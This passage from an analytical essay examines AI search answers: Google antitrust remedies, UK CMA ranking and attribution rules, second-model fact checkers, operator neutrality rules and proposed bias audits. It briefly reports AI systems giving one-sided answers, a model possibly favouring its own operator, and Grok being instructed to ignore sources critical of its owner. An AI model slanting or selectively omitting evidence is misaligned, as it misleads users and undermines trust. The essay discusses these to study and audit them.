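With q = 20% and m = 12.5%, one layer omits the page 30% of the time, and two layers both omit it about 21% of the time. If their omissions were fully independent, the second figure would be 9%. Rivals that search separate indexes could therefore provide a much better check, though each would have to pay for its own index.

American courts may force Google to help its rivals. In 2024, the federal judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The remedies he ordered in 2025 require Google to give qualifying competitors, which can include AI companies, some data from its index and about how people use its results, but no advertising data. Google must also supply search results that these competitors can show to their own users.

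These remedies might not let rival chatbots write answers from Google's results. *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results* (Koenig, 2026) reports that the technical committee overseeing the remedies told the court in November 2026 that Google could share results with AI companies while blocking "grounding", the use of those results as the basis for a model's answer. If the court adopts that restriction, a chatbot could show Google's links beside its answer but would need to find its evidence elsewhere. The links would help readers check the answer, but the remedies wouldn't lead to several AI systems writing answers from the same index.

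The remedies were also running late. *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays* (Koenig, 2026) reports that Mehta expressed concern about the delays on 30 October, nearly a year after his final order. Google accuses the enforcers of demanding more than he ordered, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

Both sides have appealed. Google argues that it earned its dominance by competing on merit (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The federal government wants the appeals court to uphold the finding of monopoly but stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). State enforcers want to ban Google from paying to be the default search engine (Dreid, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying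 To Be Default*, 2026). Defaults matter here because a better AI layer makes little difference if few people encounter it.

*DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* (Koenig, 2026) reports that Google and the Justice Department jointly asked in October 2026 for a hearing as early as 9 December. If Google overturns the monopoly finding, its duty to share data and results will probably end too.

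The UK has done less to open its search market. KGI (2026), a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, told the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) that its proposed rules would do little to give competitors data, syndicated results or ways to reach users. The CMA later consulted on a separate requirement about user choice and was still analysing the responses when it published them on 26 October (*Google's general search services*, 2026).

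### Whether people would choose the more informative answer

Competition helps readers only if they prefer answers that inform them, or if someone compares the answers on their behalf. The first condition may not hold. People rated YouChat highly for usefulness even though it gave few citations, and they trusted invalid references, which suggests that operators may gain little by paying for good evidence.

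People may also pick an AI layer whose answers match their views. Someone who distrusts vaccines could choose one that gives well-cited answers supporting that distrust and never challenging it. Deep research systems already give one-sided answers to many loaded questions, so this wouldn't require a deliberately partisan product.

When an operator has rivals, journalists and auditors can compare their products. If three layers mention the regulators' view of aspartame and the fourth never does, the omission is easy to notice and publicise. This could benefit even people who never switch products, as could the threat of losing customers if it makes an operator more careful.

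An experiment could show which effect is stronger. Researchers would ask people their views on a subject such as water fluoridation, then assign them at random to one of three groups. The first would use a single AI layer, the second would choose from several whose outlooks were labelled, and the third would see two answers side by side with the differences marked. Everyone would then answer questions about the evidence, including the best evidence against their own view. If the second group mostly chose layers that shared their views and knew less about the opposing evidence than the first, choice alone would have left people less informed. If the third group knew the most, regulators should care more about whether people can compare answers than about how many products there are.

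### A second model that checks the first

A model from another operator could check each answer automatically, which wouldn't depend on readers opening two products. It could open the cited pages and flag unsupported claims. The judge models that Leung and colleagues tested give an idea of how well this would work. Suppose that an answer service makes 100 claims, of which 11 are unsupported, and that the judges make mistakes at the same rates as on the difficult report in that study:

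| Checker | Supported claims flagged | Unsupported claims flagged | Unsupported claims missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (GPT-5.4-mini) | About 16 | 9 or 10 | 1 or 2 |
| Strict (GPT-OSS-120B) | About 42 | About 11 | Almost none |

About 37% of the lenient checker's warnings would be correct, and only about 20% of the strict one's. Readers would soon learn to ignore the warnings. Checkers may do better on easier claims, but the example shows that catching most errors isn't enough when most claims are sound.

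This kind of check also can't find a missing source. To find one, the second model has to research the question itself, preferably with another search engine and without seeing the first answer. It could then report, for example, a regulator's review that the first answer left out. This roughly doubles the cost of an answer, and both models may still miss the same sources if they were trained on similar text. Anyone can run this check themselves with two chatbots, but an operator has little reason to put a competitor's criticism on its own page.

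### What operators promise about neutrality

Operators also publish rules for their models. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution both direct the model to treat contested questions fairly and warn against giving weak positions equal weight just to seem balanced.

Under the 2025 versions of the Model Spec, a model should by default take an objective point of view, describe the significant positions and give each one attention in proportion to its support. It must not steer users towards an agenda of its own, including through selective emphasis or by omitting viewpoints. A model that followed this rule wouldn't write a one-sided answer about aspartame, for example, unless someone asked for one.

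Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, compares Claude's role to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant. By default, Claude should offer balanced information, use neutral terms and usually keep its opinions on divisive subjects to itself. Where the evidence is clear, it should state the conclusion plainly, even if some people dislike it. This leaves more to Claude's judgment, because it must first decide whether reasonable people disagree about the question.

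These rules affect how a model words its answers, what it leaves out and how it weighs sources. They have less effect on which pages the search engine returns, and they don't bind other operators. Companies that build products on these models can also change some of the defaults, so the same model may follow different rules in another company's product.

Outsiders can test compliance by asking matched questions, such as "Why is aspartame dangerous?" and "Why is aspartame safe?" Both answers from a neutral model should include the same main evidence. Anthropic has released a similar test for political subjects. Because answers vary, testers need to repeat each pair many times.

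Testers could separate the model's choices from the search engine's by giving the model a fixed set of pages. They could then swap the publishers' names or reorder the pages and see whether the conclusion changed. To check for bias toward the operator, they could ask about lawsuits against the operator and similar lawsuits against its competitors. If the model consistently made more excuses for its operator, that would be evidence of a breach, though it wouldn't show whether anyone intended it.

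Published rules are useful because critics can hold the operator to them, even though they are easy to publish and the operator can change them whenever it likes. xAI would have found it harder to defend Grok's instruction to ignore certain sources if it had publicly promised never to exclude sources for criticising its owner.

### What European and British law require

The Digital Services Act puts its strictest duties on services that the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Google Search, which includes AI Overviews, has had this status since 2023. Google must assess the systemic risks of the service, including risks to public health, elections, civic debate and media diversity. It must do this every year, and before it introduces a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. It must then take reasonable steps to reduce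 them, and the Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover if it does not comply.

The law therefore covers almost any choice that creates a large enough risk, including how the algorithms work. But it doesn't define a fair summary or set a minimum level of support for claims. A slanted answer isn't a breach by itself, and an operator can argue that its chosen measures were reasonable. The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" in a different sense. Sadeddine and colleagues explain that it presumes such a risk when developers use more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train a model, regardless of how many people read the model's answers.

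The UK rules are narrower and more precise. The CMA's *Notice under Section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, dated 17 June 2026, takes effect six months later, on 17 December. It requires Google to use objective and non-discriminatory criteria for ordinary results, for results shown within AI Overviews and AI Mode, and for the position of ordinary results relative to those features. Applied to a search about aspartame, it would work roughly like this:

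| What Google might do | What the requirement means |
|---|---|
| Favour a newspaper's link because the newspaper advertises with Google | Forbidden |
| Lower a newspaper's ranking because it has opted out of AI Overviews | Forbidden |
| Rank its own product above an equivalent one by different criteria | Forbidden, except for up to six months while testing a new feature |
| Put the overview above the ordinary results | Allowed if objective criteria justify it |
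| Call an industry association "critics" in the overview | Probably not covered, because the rules concern results and not the text around them |
| Put an advertisement for a diet drink beside the overview | Not covered |

Google must also explain its ranking criteria publicly. It must give 30 business days' notice of changes that publishers can respond to, and 15 business days' notice of other significant changes that it can explain. If at least 50 publishers report harm to a market within 30 business days of a change, Google must inform the CMA. A change that harms readers without harming publishers might never trigger this requirement.

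The CMA faced the same problems of gaming and secrecy that affect search logs. Its *Interpretative Notes in Relation to the Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* allow Google to withhold details of a change if publishing them would help people manipulate results or seriously harm its business. When Google withholds something for business reasons, it must tell the CMA what it left out and why, so the CMA can check the reason even though the public can't.

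Some companies wanted "objective" to refer to standards that outsiders could verify, but the CMA thought the word was clear enough without a definition. Without one, a breach could be hard to prove, since Google can describe many different rankings as attempts to show the most relevant pages. Google complained that the CMA had underestimated the costs of the rules. The CMA estimated that an increase of less than 0.01% in the value of Google's search service would be enough to cover those costs.

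The UK's CMA imposed a separate requirement on 3 June 2026 that deals more directly with citations. Google must let publishers opt out of AI features, take reasonable steps to attribute their content clearly and accurately, and give readers a clear way to reach it. Verdict's *UK’s CMA imposes new rules on Google search to protect publishers* reports that Google has nine months to comply, until March 2027. After that, Google could be in breach if an overview credited the wrong newspaper, but probably not if it accurately cited only the alarming articles about aspartame.
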